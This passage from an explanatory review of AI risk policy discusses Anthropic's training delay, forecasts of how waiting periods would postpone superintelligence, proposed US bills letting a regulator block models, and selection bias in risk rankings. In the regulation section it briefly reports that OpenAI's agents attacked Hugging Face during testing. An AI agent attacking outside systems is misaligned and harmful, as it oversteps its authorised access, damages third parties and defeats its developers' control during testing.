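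The delay is also evidence against the simplest racing model, in which no developer would choose to fall behind its rivals. But Anthropic may gain something in return. Amodei writes that many people have joined the company because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond to those practices too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns once training begins.

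The delay might have benefits that this estimate does not measure. Six weeks of security work, for example, could prevent the theft of a model even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. But the estimate suggests that postponing one training run gives society hardly any more time to prepare.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows estimates from two groups of forecasters, who assumed that the rule continued to apply as AI research became automated.

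| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

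In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85, and Häggström thinks the driver should stop.

Whether Anthropic has corrected enough depends on how wrong its estimate of the danger could be. A bidder in an auction can calculate how much to lower its bid if it knows the margin of error in its estimate, but nobody knows the margin of error for estimates of an AI catastrophe. A careful AI developer also remains exposed to the mistakes of a careless one, whereas an oil company that lowers its bids protects itself from overpaying whatever its rivals do.

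### Proposals to let the government refuse

If an outside body could block models, as drug regulators can block drugs, its judgement would replace that of the most hopeful developer. So far, American companies have mainly made voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

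Congress has moved towards stronger measures. Earlier in September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would let the government block models but would also override state AI laws. By December 4, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. None had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in other ways:

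- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
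- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so requiring government approval only for public release would not have prevented the attack. The SAFE AI Act covers this gap better, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

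The regulator would also have weaker evidence than a drug authority. A company can show that a drug works by giving it to some patients and not to others, but no similar trial can measure the chance that a model will cause a global catastrophe. Lifland therefore expects disputes over which models to block. He still supports giving the regulator this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

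Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), whose work Choi and colleagues discuss, find that a tax on expected harm falls short of the best outcome because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the danger. Such a tax might seem simpler than a power to refuse, but they propose separate rules for experiments and for public release, much like the rules for drugs.

An American approval requirement would bind only developers under American law. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A refusal that lasted longer than that could leave the decision to a developer in another country. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

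### Selection among warnings

People who campaign against AI are also a self-selected group. Suppose that everyone's estimate of the danger is unbiased, with normally distributed errors, and that the most hopeful sixth of people build AI while the most worried sixth campaign against it. The average builder would then underestimate the danger by 1.5 standard deviations, and the average campaigner would overestimate it by the same amount. Their estimates would differ by three standard deviations on average, even though neither group knew more than the other. Developers' estimates should therefore be compared with those of people who have joined neither side.

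According to titotal, people who rank many possible threats to humanity will tend to put an overestimated one at the top, just as a founder tends to choose a business idea she has overrated. In titotal's simulation, a researcher assesses 100 threats, most of which have a true chance of causing extinction well below one in a million. The researcher's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the top-ranked threat is about 60,000 times less likely to cause extinction than the researcher estimates.

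This figure depends on the size of the assumed errors. The largest of 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, and one standard deviation here is a factor of 100. If all the threats were equally dangerous, the top one would therefore look about 100,000 times more dangerous than it is. With only ten threats, the overestimate would be about a thousandfold.

Threats with less evidence behind them are especially likely to be ranked as the most dangerous. In another simulation, estimates of danger were typically off by up to a factor of ten for half of the threats and up to a factor of a hundred for the other half. The top threat from the more uncertain group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the better-understood group, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. titotal sees a parallel with AI and nuclear war.

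In one of several objections on the forum where the post appeared, dan.pandori argued that the choice of numbers explains the result, because the errors vary far more than the true dangers. titotal reran the simulation with smaller errors and more varied dangers, and the top threat was still overestimated more than a hundredfold in the median case. That is far below the original factor of 60,000, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

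Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model all but rules out serious threats. In the original version, each threat has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying a true extinction risk of 1% or more. Jack_S added that people revise their estimates of AI risk instead of drawing a number once and keeping it. Researchers from different backgrounds identified the danger, often before anyone ranked it against others, and they can now observe how AI systems behave. On the point about different backgrounds, titotal replied that early overestimates may have spread through a close-knit community whose members influenced one another. This is possible, but it is a historical claim that a simulation cannot establish.

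Even if titotal is right about the overestimate, working on the top-ranked threat may still make sense. MaxReith pointed out that when all the estimates are equally uncertain, that threat remains the best choice on average. The ranking should change only when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

How far someone should lower an estimate depends on what they believed before making it. Jim Buhler noted that people who compare health charities have the results of many earlier programmes, so they have good reason to doubt a new one that seems extraordinarily effective. Nobody has a comparable record for threats that could end humanity.
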